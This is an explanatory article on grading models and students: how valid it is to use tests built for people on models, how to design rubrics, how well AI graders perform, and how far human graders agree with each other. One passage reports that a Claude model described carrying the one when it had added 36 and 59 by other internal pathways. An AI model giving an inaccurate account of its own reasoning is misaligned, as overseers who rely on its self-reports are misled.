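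The post's best objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions too, and nobody gave these tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only with examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make.

Newer work still finds gaps of this kind, though their size varies widely. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly identified what a character in a story knew 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time about what the character would do or whether that behaviour was reasonable. On other tests the gap was small, and on one a Qwen model did better at the applied questions. Some of the gap closed when the researchers changed how they elicited answers, so the models already had part of the ability. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*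 (2026) compared judging whether an answer is acceptable with listing the acceptable answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much better at judging when the task involved code. But both had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and people also find it easier to recognise a good answer than to think of all of them.

### Why a test made for people can fail

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and call the correct one *f*\*. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations, *F*ₕ, is small. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that only *f*\*, among the interpretations in *F*ₕ, answers correctly. A student who gets the whole keystone right must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce those answers.

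Suppose students in the rainfall exercise make only two mistakes, starting the count at 1 and forgetting to leave out negative readings. The input 1, −5, 3 is then a keystone by itself, because the correct average is 2, while the first mistake gives 1.33 and the second gives −0.33. Program B, which computes the midpoint, also gives 2. The test is still sound for students if none of them would think of using the midpoint, but a correct answer from a system that might use it doesn't show that the system computed the average.

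A test designed for people therefore works for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. The evidence above suggests that they do only in part, which isn't enough, because a single misunderstanding that people don't have can defeat a keystone. Few people who build benchmarks check for this. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of benchmarks, found that 38% reuse questions from existing benchmarks or exams and that only half justify the claim that they measure what they should.

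The LessWrong post replies that keystones don't exist for people either. This objection has some merit, because even the Force Concept Inventory gives credit to some students who reasoned badly. The case against using human exams on models therefore depends on the exams giving models undeserved credit more often than they give it to people.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that in people, the abilities to explain a thing, do it and spot mistakes in it usually go together, so teachers can infer one from another. But a language model's output comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, and different ones may support each ability. Researchers traced a Claude model's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimated a total near 92 and another that computed the last digit, 5, which together give 95. Asked how it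 had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, a valid method but not the one it had used.

The same argument makes failure harder to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on balancing parentheses in which models failed because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They would describe GPT-4o's bad rhyme similarly, since something in the model could define the scheme and detect the error, even if it didn't control the writing. Millière (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warns against overlooking side factors that prevent a model from showing an ability, and against dismissing a method because it isn't the human one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that comparisons often give people instructions and practice trials but give models neither.

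A grader can accept all this and still fail the poem because it doesn't rhyme, whatever the internal cause. Whether the model has the ability matters for what to do next, because a better prompt may bring out an ability that is present, while a missing one requires more training or a different model.

### Whether enough varied cases settle it

Some people think a grader has no need to ask what a model understands if it gives the right outputs across enough varied cases. Mancoridis and colleagues' definitions support this view more than their conclusions do. In their framework, having a concept just means classifying every example correctly, so the dispute is over which examples to check and how many.

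Exams for people rely on a few well-chosen questions because people get tired and teachers have limited time, but a grader can give a model thousands. The grader can ask for 300 haikus on random topics instead of a definition of a haiku. A model that fails 1% of the time would write all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 correct haikus are good evidence that a model's failure rate on such topics is below 1%. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this kind of inference as long as the later questions come from the same source as the tested ones.

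Queloz and Beckmann's objection concerns unusual cases. A doctor consults a model because a case is unusual, and a 95% score on ordinary cases is little evidence of how the model will do on this one. She could look at the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she wants to find out. They conclude that she has to know something about the process inside the model. But few graders can examine that process, and Queloz and Beckmann show how easily such an examination misleads. Someone who found only the pathway in Claude that estimates a sum as "near 92" might decide that Claude can't add.

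Most graders can only choose better test cases. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model that classified film reviews reliably, but partly by relying on the actors' names. Changing an actor's name often reversed the classification. As with program B, the number of cases matters less than whether they distinguish a model that grasps the concept from one that relies on shortcuts. Teachers can choose such cases using decades of student errors, but nobody has a comparable record for a model released last month.

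## Writing rubrics that give credit for the right approach

Better test cases would expose program B, but they would hardly help program A, which fails on nearly every input because of a single character. To give A credit, a grader has to read the program and score its method. A rubric sets in advance how much each part of the method is worth.

The simple rubric below for the rainfall exercise has five criteria worth 2 points each. A grader can give 1 point for a criterion that the program partly meets.

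| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 99999 | 2 | 2 |
| Skips negative readings | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps a total of the valid readings | 2 | 0 |
| Counts the valid readings | 1 | 0 |
| Divides the total by the count | 2 | 0 |
| Score out of 10 | 9 | 4 |

A loses a point because its count starts at 1. It keeps both points for the division, since dividing the total by the count is right and it has already lost a point for the bad count. B reads its input correctly but earns nothing for the average, because it never computes one. The rubric therefore ranks A above B, even though B passed on the first three test inputs and A failed.

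### The main design choices

A grader could instead make one overall judgement, using a scale that describes each level in words. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, Chen, Chow and colleagues (2025) began with such a scale for an electrical engineering question about whether a system is linear. Students got 5 marks for a complete proof in proper notation, 3 or 4 for the right conclusion with a flawed proof, and 0 to 2 for anything less. Chen and colleagues then replaced the scale with five yes-or-no questions worth one mark each, such as whether the solution correctly proves additivity (that adding two inputs adds their outputs).

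An overall judgement can reflect how the parts of a solution fit together, while separate criteria show where it gained or lost marks. Grading each criterion separately can also change how harshly a grader marks. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade 80 students' answers to a Java exam worth 35 points. Its scores averaged about 3 points above those of human graders when it was given the whole rubric at once, but 11.5 points below when it was given one criterion at a time. Pathak and colleagues think that a model given a single criterion awards zero unless the code fully meets it.

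A rubric can be general enough for any exercise or specific to one question. One general rubric that Pathak and colleagues tested gives 10 points for a program's format, 15 each for time and memory use, and 60 for correctness. A and B are equally tidy and efficient, so both could get 40 of the 100 points before the grader considers whether they calculate an average. The five rainfall criteria avoid this problem, but someone has to write new criteria for every exercise.

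The rainfall rubric adds points for steps. A grader can also start from full marks and deduct points for errors, which still gives A 9. B is harder to grade this way because its whole approach counts as one error, so if a wrong formula loses 2 points, B gets 8. However, a correct program that uses an unexpected method loses no points, whereas an additive rubric would withhold points for every listed step it doesn't use. Deductions also need a rule for missing work. For example, one of Chen and colleagues' five questions is whether the solution contains any incorrect notation, and the answer for a blank page is no.

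A cap limits the score no matter how many points the work has earned. A program that keeps the right total and count but prints the total without dividing would get 8 out of 10 on the rainfall rubric, although it never outputs an average. A cap of 5 for such programs would prevent that. The convention described in 2011 sets a cap of zero for programs that add a negative number or the 99999 to the total.

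Some rubrics also list things that earn no credit, so that graders don't reward work that only resembles progress. For the rainfall exercise, the list might include creating a variable called `total` and never adding to it, or writing in a comment that an average is a total divided by a count.

### A marking scheme for an olympiad proof

Mathematics competitions use all of these devices. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a collection of 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, which experts scored from 0 to 7. For each problem, the experts had a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the official solution. Ma and colleagues based their instructions to Gemini on guidance from Evan Chen, who has written marking schemes for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad.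 At least 4 of the 7 points had to go to the main idea and critical steps, and graders were to apply only the largest deduction.

The example is Problem 2 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A polynomial *P* of degree *n* has no repeated roots and is not zero at *x* = 0. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants must prove that *P* has a root that is not a real number.

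The official solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It first keeps only *k* + 1 of the roots, so that *n* = *k* + 1. Removing one root at a time then gives *n* different polynomials of degree *k*, each with a zero coefficient somewhere. The zero can't be the first or last coefficient, which leaves *n* − 2 positions for *n* polynomials, so two of them must have a zero in the same position. Removing both of the corresponding roots from *P* then leaves a polynomial with two adjacent zero coefficients, which is impossible if its roots are all real and different.

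| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to *n* = *k* + 1, or fully proves the case *k* = 1 | 1 |
| Shows that two polynomials have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Deduces that there are two neighbouring zeros | 2 |
| Proves that such a polynomial can't have all real, distinct roots (1 point for a partial proof) | 2 |

The scheme caps the score at 6 if the proof doesn't justify the reduction, at 5 if the proof of the last step is flawed, and at 3 if the argument stops after the second checkpoint. A proof loses 1 point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that the two removed roots are different. Contestants get no points for merely stating theorems, working through specific examples, claiming the reduction without a reason, or observing that none of the roots is zero.

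Only the cap of 5 is likely to change a score. A proof that is complete except for a partly correct last step adds up to 6, but the cap removes the point for the partial proof if the grader considers that step flawed. The other caps make little difference, because an argument that stops after the second checkpoint has at most 3 points without a cap, and one that doesn't justify the reduction should already have lost the point for it.

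### What experts disliked about machine-written schemes

Two experts rated 36 of Gemini's schemes during development, and both gave 35 at least 2 out of 3, meaning mostly correct. Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave partial credit for stating a lemma, definition or formula, without requiring a proof or any sign of why it mattered. A contestant who writes down the right lemma may know how to finish the proof or may just remember that such problems often use it, so points for the statement alone reward surface correctness. The USAMO scheme avoids this by giving no points for merely stating a theorem.

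The experts also found that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For the first problem of the 2024 USEMO, the machine-written schemes divided the points among the official solution's steps. Evan Chen's scheme based them on the strength of the bound a contestant had justified, so a contestant could earn points for proving a weaker bound by another route. The experts pointed out that a model given only the official solution can't anticipate the other routes. The prompt that Ma and colleagues published requires a separate list of checkpoints for each legitimate approach, with the grader using whichever list gives the highest score, but someone still has to think of the approaches.

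A third complaint was that adding up points step by step doesn't match public contest rubrics. One of Evan Chen's schemes, for a problem about the digits 2023 appearing in many number bases, offers 1 or 2 points for partial progress that misses the main difficulty, and these points can't be added together. A complete solution gets 7, minus 1 or 2 for smaller faults. In the USAMO scheme, by contrast, a contestant who never proves the last step can still get 5. Which scheme is better depends on what the score is for. A partial proof is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on it, but someone training a student or a model may want to distinguish a nearly finished proof from one barely begun.

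### Turning points into a pass

Benchmarks often convert rubric points back into a pass or a fail. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 60 research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists designed each problem to take at least three to five hours and wrote a 10-point rubric for it that covers the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. A language model applies the rubric, and 7 points or more counts as a success. In the evaluation OpenAI first published in December 2025, the best models succeeded on 25% of the problems.

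Wang and colleagues describe each rubric item as pass or fail, but one of their sample rubrics, for a question about phthalocyanines (a family of ring-shaped molecules), gives half points. An answer gets 1 point for explaining why the traditional way of making these molecules gives chemists little control over certain positions in the ring. It gets half a point for mentioning the method's limitations without discussing those positions.

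With a pass mark of 7, A passes the rainfall exercise and B fails, but the program that prints the total without dividing also passes, with 8 points. A solution can miss any 3 points and still pass, even the points that matter most, unless the rubric gives the essential step more weight or caps the score of work that lacks it. Scores of 7 and 10 also count as the same result. Wang and colleagues note that others could use the average number of points or a different threshold.

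### When a question-specific rubric helps

Pathak and colleagues tested general and question-specific rubrics on two sets of student code: the Java exam and 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website. For each set, they combined scores from several runs of language models and measured their correlation with human graders' scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Work graded | General rubric | Question-specific rubric |
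|---|---|---|
| Java exam | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Algorithm problems | 0.56 | 0.83 |

They attribute the difference to how much the students' solutions varied. The exam gave students a template and step-by-step instructions, so most of their code resembled the model solution, which graders could see under either rubric. The algorithm problems could be solved in several ways. One was to determine whether two words are anagrams, and its rubric had three separate lists of steps. A student could keep one table of letter counts, adding for the first word and subtracting for the second, or keep a table for each word and compare them, or sort the letters of each word and compare the results. Each method was worth 4 points. Another valid but slower method, crossing out each letter of the first word in the second, fits none of the lists.

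The gain on the algorithm problems probably overstates the effect of the specific rubric alone. The human graders used the same rubric, so a model that followed it was bound to agree with them more often. The models with the specific rubric also had an extra step, in which they identified the student's approach first.

One exam answer shows how such a rubric can both succeed and fail. The student had to write a method that reads cricketers' details from a file. The code created its list with `new List<Player>()`, which Java doesn't allow, so the program wouldn't compile and would fail every test. The human graders gave it 8 points out of 9, taking off only the point for creating the list. But one of those 8 points was for opening "the specified file", and the student's code ignored the file name it received and always opened `InputCricketData.csv`, a shortcut that works only for that file.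 That point was a false positive, even though the criterion was quite precise.

### Strict and liberal marking

Graders can also apply the same rubric more or less generously. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) compared two grading policies on a seven-question discrete mathematics exam taken by 28 students. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but didn't allow the grader to infer missing reasoning.

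All six language models tested came closer to the human scores under the liberal policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0. But its correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, and for most of the other models the correlation barely changed. A lower error doesn't necessarily mean a grader is better at judging which students did well. If a grader marks everyone five points too low, adding five points to every score removes the error but leaves the students in the same order.

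The comparison also favours the liberal policy because Sapkota and Murshed added it after seeing that the strict one was too harsh in preliminary grading. With only 28 students, even the fall in Gemini's correlation could be due to chance. The study does show that a few sentences about generosity can change an exam total by several points, so the rubric writer should include them instead of leaving each grader to decide how generous to be.

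### How precise the criteria should be

Precise criteria leave a grader with less to decide, but they can penalise a valid method that their author didn't expect. Consider a third rainfall program, which updates the average after each valid reading:

```python
count = count + 1
average = average + (rain - average) / count
```

This program is correct. If the average of the first *n* − 1 readings is *m*, they add up to (*n* − 1)*m*. Including a new reading *x* makes the average ((*n* − 1)*m* + *x*)/*n*, which equals *m* + (*x* − *m*)/*n*, the formula in the code. But the program never keeps a total or divides one by the count, so it gets 6 out of 10 on the rainfall rubric. With a pass mark of 7, it fails, while A, which prints wrong answers, passes.

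Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. They ask whether the student proves additivity, homogeneity (that scaling an input scales its output), and that any linear combination of two solutions is also a solution. The last proof covers the other two properties, so a student who gives only that proof has shown that the system is linear. But a grader who reads the questions literally would give that student 3 marks out of 5.

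In their study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 71 such questions about 50 student submissions, and 92.5% of its answers matched the ones two researchers had agreed on. Valid methods the researchers hadn't anticipated accounted for 13.2% of the mismatches. Nearly half came from differences in interpretation, which yes-or-no questions are supposed to reduce. For example, the model faulted a student for defining a repeating signal by *x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − *T*) instead of the more usual *x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + *T*), though the two mean the same. Chen and colleagues say the yes-or-no format was crucial to the high accuracy. They may be right, but they didn't have the model grade the same work with partial marks, so there is nothing to compare the 92.5% with.

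Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, compared fixed and flexible rubrics on calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. One question asked for the sum of a geometric series with first term 4/729 and common ratio 2/3. The fixed rubric allotted one point each for the ratio, the first term, and the summation with its final value. The flexible rubric allotted all 3 points for coherent reasoning and an answer that simplifies to 4/243. One student wrote the right expression, (2²/3⁶)/(1 − 2/3), among confusing notation. A language model gave the solution 2 points with the fixed rubric and 3 with the flexible one, the same score a teaching assistant had given.

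With the fixed rubric, the model took off half a point because the notation around the first term was unclear, although the term was right. It took off another half point partly because the student hadn't simplified the answer to 4/243. Even a point-by-point rubric can be ambiguous. Under this one, the final answer "must simplify to" 4/243, which can mean that the student has to simplify it or just that it has to equal 4/243.

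Yu and colleagues graded each answer with both rubrics and kept the higher score. On the four quizzes where they compared the options, this came closer to the teaching assistants' scores than either rubric alone. But their system generally marked lower than the assistants did, by 0.4 points on average across the study, so a rule that can only raise scores would tend to bring them closer to the assistants' anyway.

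Independent reviewers also checked 3,851 graded answers. Apart from misread handwriting, they found two main kinds of error. The system marked down valid methods that weren't in the rubric, and it was too lenient with explanations that followed the rubric's familiar steps but contained wrong reasoning. A list of expected steps can therefore produce both false negatives and false positives, because the grader compares the work with the list instead of checking whether the argument holds.

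One remedy is to describe what a method has to achieve instead of how it should work. The last three rainfall criteria could become a single 6-point criterion: the program's method gives the average for any list of valid readings. The running-average program would then get full marks, and B would still get 4. But the grader would have to work out that the formula in the code is right, which precise criteria are meant to spare the grader from doing. How much freedom to allow therefore depends on the grader. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the marking schemes as a reference and not a checklist. They also tried different instructions on three language models. The strongest did best with the same freedom, while the other two did better when told to follow the scheme literally.

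Another remedy, recommended by Sapkota and Murshed, is to try the rubric on a sample of answers first and add rules for unforeseen strategies and mistakes. A teacher who finds the running-average program in the sample can add it as a second accepted method worth the same 6 points. If the teacher first sees it after grading half the class, they have to go back and check whether anyone else lost points for it.

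## How far human graders agree

A teacher who grades alone can go back and correct earlier scores after seeing a method they didn't expect. In a large course, several people share the grading, so a student's score can depend on who reads the program. *Inter-rater reliability* is how closely graders agree when they score the same work independently. It also matters to developers of AI graders, who usually test their systems against human scores.

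### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same label. Suppose two graders label 100 solutions sound or unsound and agree on 90. That could happen with a set of mostly sound solutions or with an evenly divided set:

| | Mostly sound set | Evenly divided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say sound | 85 | 45 |
| Both graders say unsound | 5 | 45 |
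| Only grader 1 says sound | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader 2 says sound | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the mostly sound set, each grader calls 90 solutions sound and 10 unsound. By chance, both would say "sound" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unsound" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. In the evenly divided set, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

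High percentage agreement is easy to reach when unsound work is rare. Someone who marked every solution in the mostly sound set as sound, without reading any, would agree with either grader on 90 of them, as often as the graders agree with each other. On the evenly divided set, the same person would agree with either grader on only 50. The documentation of GATE, a toolkit for analysing text, suggests reporting agreement on each category alongside kappa. In the mostly sound set, when one grader calls a solution sound, the other agrees 94% of the time. When one calls a solution unsound, the other agrees only half the time, and this is the figure that matters for catching programs like B.

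Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on lopsided sets. If both graders give every item the same label, *p*ₑ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The coders in *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026) agreed on 89% to 100% of items, but for several criteria the scores varied too little to calculate kappa. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the mostly sound set, which fairly describes how often the graders will agree on similar work in future. Kappa is more informative about whether they can agree on which solutions are unsound. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests planning reliability studies with similar numbers of positive and negative cases to avoid the problem.

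Most grading involves more than two labels, and often more than two graders. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the measures for different designs. The main ones are:

| Measure | Formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | *p*ₒ | As a first look, beside another measure |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | The same two graders label every item, and the labels have no order |
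| Weighted kappa | 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ / Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ | The same two graders score every item on ordered levels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ | Any number of graders and most kinds of scale, even with scores missing |
| Intraclass correlation | *W* / (*W* + *G* + *E*) | Numerical scores, such as exam marks |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements between graders more than small ones. The penalty for each disagreement is often the square of the difference between the two scores, and the total is compared with the total expected by chance. Suppose two graders score one rainfall criterion on 100 programs. They agree on 30 programs at each of 0, 1 and 2 points and disagree on the other 10. If all 10 disagreements are between 0 and 1, with each grader giving the higher score five times, weighted kappa is 0.92. If they are all between 0 and 2, divided the same way, it is 0.71. Ordinary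 kappa is 0.85 in both cases.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the scores at random among the items. For the mostly sound set it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pieces of work, rather than from differences in how harsh the graders are or from anything else. Some versions leave harshness out of the total variation, so a grader who marks everyone five points low does not lower the correlation.

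No one has settled how high these numbers should be. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's popular scale, but they described their cut-offs as arbitrary, according to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes an alpha of at least 0.8 for any scoring that decides whether an AI system goes into use.

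### Twenty-eight graders and one rubric

For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2025), Messer, Brown and colleagues paid 28 students at King's College London to grade first-year Java assignments. Twenty were master's or PhD students and the rest were third-year undergraduates. Twenty-one had never graded before. Messer and colleagues say this profile is typical of graders at their university. The first-years had extended a predator-prey simulation, choosing the species and some of the features themselves.

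The 28 graders worked in seven groups of four. Everyone in a group graded the same 40 assignments independently, in two batches of 20. They used the course's rubric and gave letter grades from F to A++ for four qualities. To test each grader's consistency, the second batch included one assignment from the first, which the graders weren't told about.

| Quality | Average alpha | Average AC2 | Average change on regrading |
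|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.220 | 0.629 | 1.79 grades |
| Code elegance | 0.099 | 0.592 | 1.25 grades |
| Readability | 0.046 | 0.638 | 1.36 grades |
| Documentation | 0.055 | 0.596 | 1.57 grades |

No group reached an alpha of 0.667 for any quality. For correctness, alpha ranged from −0.07 to 0.45. AC2, the version of Gwet's measure for ordered grades, is much higher here because only about a tenth of the grades were below B−. The low alphas therefore partly reflect how similar the grades were. But none of the AC2 averages reaches 0.667 either, and some disagreements were large on any measure.

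The four graders in the most consistent group gave one assignment a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program did all the basic tasks and some of the optional ones but opened three windows, one of which had no visible purpose. The two stricter graders penalised the windows heavily, while the other two focused on what worked. Researchers call this the hawk-dove effect. Another assignment received grades ranging from F to A+ because of a technical problem. Anonymising the programs had added files that stopped some of them from compiling, and some graders may not have followed the instruction to delete those files and regrade.

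The rubric's wording also left room for disagreement. For correctness, a program earned a D if it worked incorrectly on "some" inputs and a C if it worked correctly on the majority, so a program that failed on a fifth of its inputs fit both descriptions. Grades varied most in the middle of the scale, and graders came closest to agreement on programs that wouldn't compile or contained no student code.

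Twenty-two graders didn't notice the repeated assignment, and only one of them gave it the same four grades both times. Yet 24 of the 28 graders said in interviews that they had graded consistently. The scale had 14 grades, but about nine-tenths of all grades given fell within the seven from B− to A++, so a shift of 1.79 grades is larger than it may sound. Each grader had only one repeat, so the evidence about any individual is weak, but the overall pattern is clear.

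Graders agreed with each other most about correctness, but individual graders were least consistent with themselves about it. Messer and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers have settled preferences about style. If those preferences differ from one grader to another, each grader will score readability fairly consistently, but the group will still disagree about it.

The study covers one open-ended assignment with a general rubric, and agreement varies widely in other studies. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people who marked exam answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.949. In *Human or AI?* (2025), an instructor and a teaching assistant used a rubric to rate ten diagrams of a student's journey. On one criterion, they agreed on three of the ten, with a kappa of 0. The 28 graders' agreement is probably towards the low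 end for programming, since many assignments leave students far fewer choices.

### When graders value different things

Graders can see the same faults in a solution and still disagree about what score it deserves. In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 physics lecturers at colleges and universities in Minnesota and asked them to score five exam solutions from 0 to 10. Two solutions reached the correct answer. Student D explained the reasoning but made two mistakes that cancelled out, while Student E wrote equations that led to the answer without any explanation. The interviewers had marked the errors in boxes so that every lecturer could see them.

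Twelve lecturers scored D higher, 13 scored E higher, and 5 scored the two equally. Scores varied more between individual lecturers than between the types of institution where they taught.

Henderson and colleagues analysed six of the interviews in detail and explained the scores by whether the lecturer or the student bore the burden of proof. Five lecturers put it on themselves and wouldn't take off points without evidence that the student had misunderstood something or ignored instructions. One of them gave D a 7.5 and E full marks, because E's solution had the right answer and "doesn't say anything stupid". The sixth lecturer expected students to prove that they understood, and gave D a 5.5 and E a 4. Five of the six also credited students with correct reasoning that was not on the page. One said that E "had in mind exactly what I had in mind".

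Almost all 30 lecturers said they tell students to show their reasoning, yet 43% of them scored E above D. A student who compares marks with classmates could conclude that explaining is risky because it exposes mistakes. Henderson and colleagues recommend that graders consistently place the burden of proof on students, or base much of the score on the quality of the argument. Either policy would give D partial credit and E little.

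The rubric has to specify how to grade steps that a solution doesn't justify, as Sapkota and Murshed's strict policy did by requiring complete justification. A more detailed list of steps would not have settled this disagreement. E's equations all appear in D's solution, with at most trivial changes, so graders who gave a point for each equation would score the two alike.

### What makes graders agree more

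Messer and colleagues summarise a 2007 review of 75 rubric studies, in which Anders Jönsson and Gunilla Svingby found that rubrics can improve reliability if they have separate scores for different aspects, are specific to the topic, and come with examples or training for graders. The King's College rubric separated the four qualities, but its descriptions were generic. In a later study of high-school teachers, Jönsson and others found only slightly more agreement when teachers scored aspects separately than when they made one overall judgement.

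Georgia Tech combined a rubric with training in a workshop for 50 teaching assistants. The assistants first graded two incorrect solutions at their own discretion, then regraded them with a rubric that assigned points to parts of the solution. The lecturers who ran the workshop say the rubric significantly reduced inconsistency, but their published summary gives no figures. A live graph also showed the assistants the spread of grades, and some may have moved towards the middle after seeing it. A comparison group that regraded without a rubric would have separated the rubric's effect from the graph's.

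Discussion also seems to help. The coders in *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* scored 20 items separately, then discussed every discrepancy until they agreed. The reliability check that followed gave 89% to 100%. In an engineering course that Messer and colleagues describe, tutors marked two assignments from previous years as benchmarks and regraded work in small groups, which reduced the variation between tutors. Students still complained of inconsistency, partly because tutors gave feedback in different ways.

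Training doesn't entirely remove differences between graders, according to the older research reviewed in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026). In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Graders at King's College with a year's experience agreed with one another about as poorly as beginners did, though each was more consistent in their own grading.

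Another approach is to organise grading so that differences between graders do less damage. In *Improving the Reliability of Grading Written-Response Coding Questions*, a paper from SIGCSE, a major computing education conference, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had each grader score one question across all submissions. A harsh grader then lowers everyone's score on that question, instead of lowering only some students' totals as happens when each grader marks whole exams. Two graders scored each question, and a score difference of more than 20% triggered adjudication.

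Jin and colleagues also used the intraclass correlation to find questions that graders were interpreting differently. The correlation was low for two questions, so they clarified the rubric and regraded. It then ranged from 0.892 to 0.967 for all answers, but from 0.831 to 0.875 when answers that scored zero were excluded. Blank answers raise the correlation because graders easily agree on them and because they widen the spread of students' scores. The lower range is a better guide to how well graders agree on partial credit.

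Averaging several graders' scores makes the result more reliable. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* graders has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Two graders raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67, and four raise it to 0.8. Starting from 0.22, the average alpha for correctness at King's College, it would take about 14 graders to reach 0.8. This figure is rough because alpha and the intraclass correlation are not quite the same. The formula also assumes that graders make unrelated errors, because averaging can't remove a mistake that they all make.

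### Agreement on the wrong score

Graders can agree perfectly on scores that aren't *valid*, meaning scores that don't measure what they are supposed to measure. Two graders who judge program B only by the first three rainfall inputs will both call it sound. If they grade a hundred programs that way, their kappa will be 1, no matter how many of the programs are shortcuts. With the precise five-part rainfall rubric, two careful graders would both give the running-average program 6 out of 10, although it is entirely correct.

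Caban writes that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." He cites an evaluation of AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Everyone who applied that benchmark's rule would have given the same scores. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* treats its 0.949 as evidence that the human scores were both reliable and valid, but it is evidence only of reliability.

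Rewarding surface correctness may even raise agreement, because graders can recognise an answer or a familiar equation more easily than a sound argument. If all 30 physics lecturers had filled in E's missing reasoning as generously as some did, they would all have given 10 out of 10 without knowing whether E had reasoned correctly.

Narrowing the task can also raise agreement while leaving out some of what the task was meant to test. Messer and colleagues could probably have got more agreement from an assignment that fixed every class and method in advance, but it would no longer have tested whether students could design a program. Jönsson and Svingby likewise conclude in their review that restricting the format of open-ended work enough to get very high reliability can reduce validity.

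Low agreement between graders limits the validity of their scores. When one grader gives a program a D for correctness and another gives it an A+, at least one of the scores is wrong, unless the graders are judging different things.

### Human scores as the standard for AI graders

Messer and colleagues had planned to use their human grades as a "gold standard" for testing automated graders, but they concluded that the idea of a gold standard might be flawed. Disagreement extends beyond students grading for the first time, since open-source maintainers have rejected human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

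Unreliable human scores make a good AI grader look worse than it is. If human errors are random, a grader that always gave the true score would correlate with a single human's scores at √*r*, where *r* is the human's reliability. That correlation would be 0.97 if *r* were 0.95, but only about 0.47 if *r* were 0.22, so a developer might reject a perfect grader.

A developer who doesn't measure how far human graders agree can't tell how much of the gap between AI and human grades comes from the AI. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants' marks on up to 56 student projects. GPT-6 Sol's totals averaged 48.1 points lower than the teaching assistants' out of 100, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's averaged 10.2 points lower. Random human error would largely cancel out over 56 projects, so a gap of 48 points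 must be systematic. But the comparison can't show whether the model was too harsh or the teaching assistants were too lenient. The AI graders also used a slightly different rubric and had no report of what happened when the code ran.

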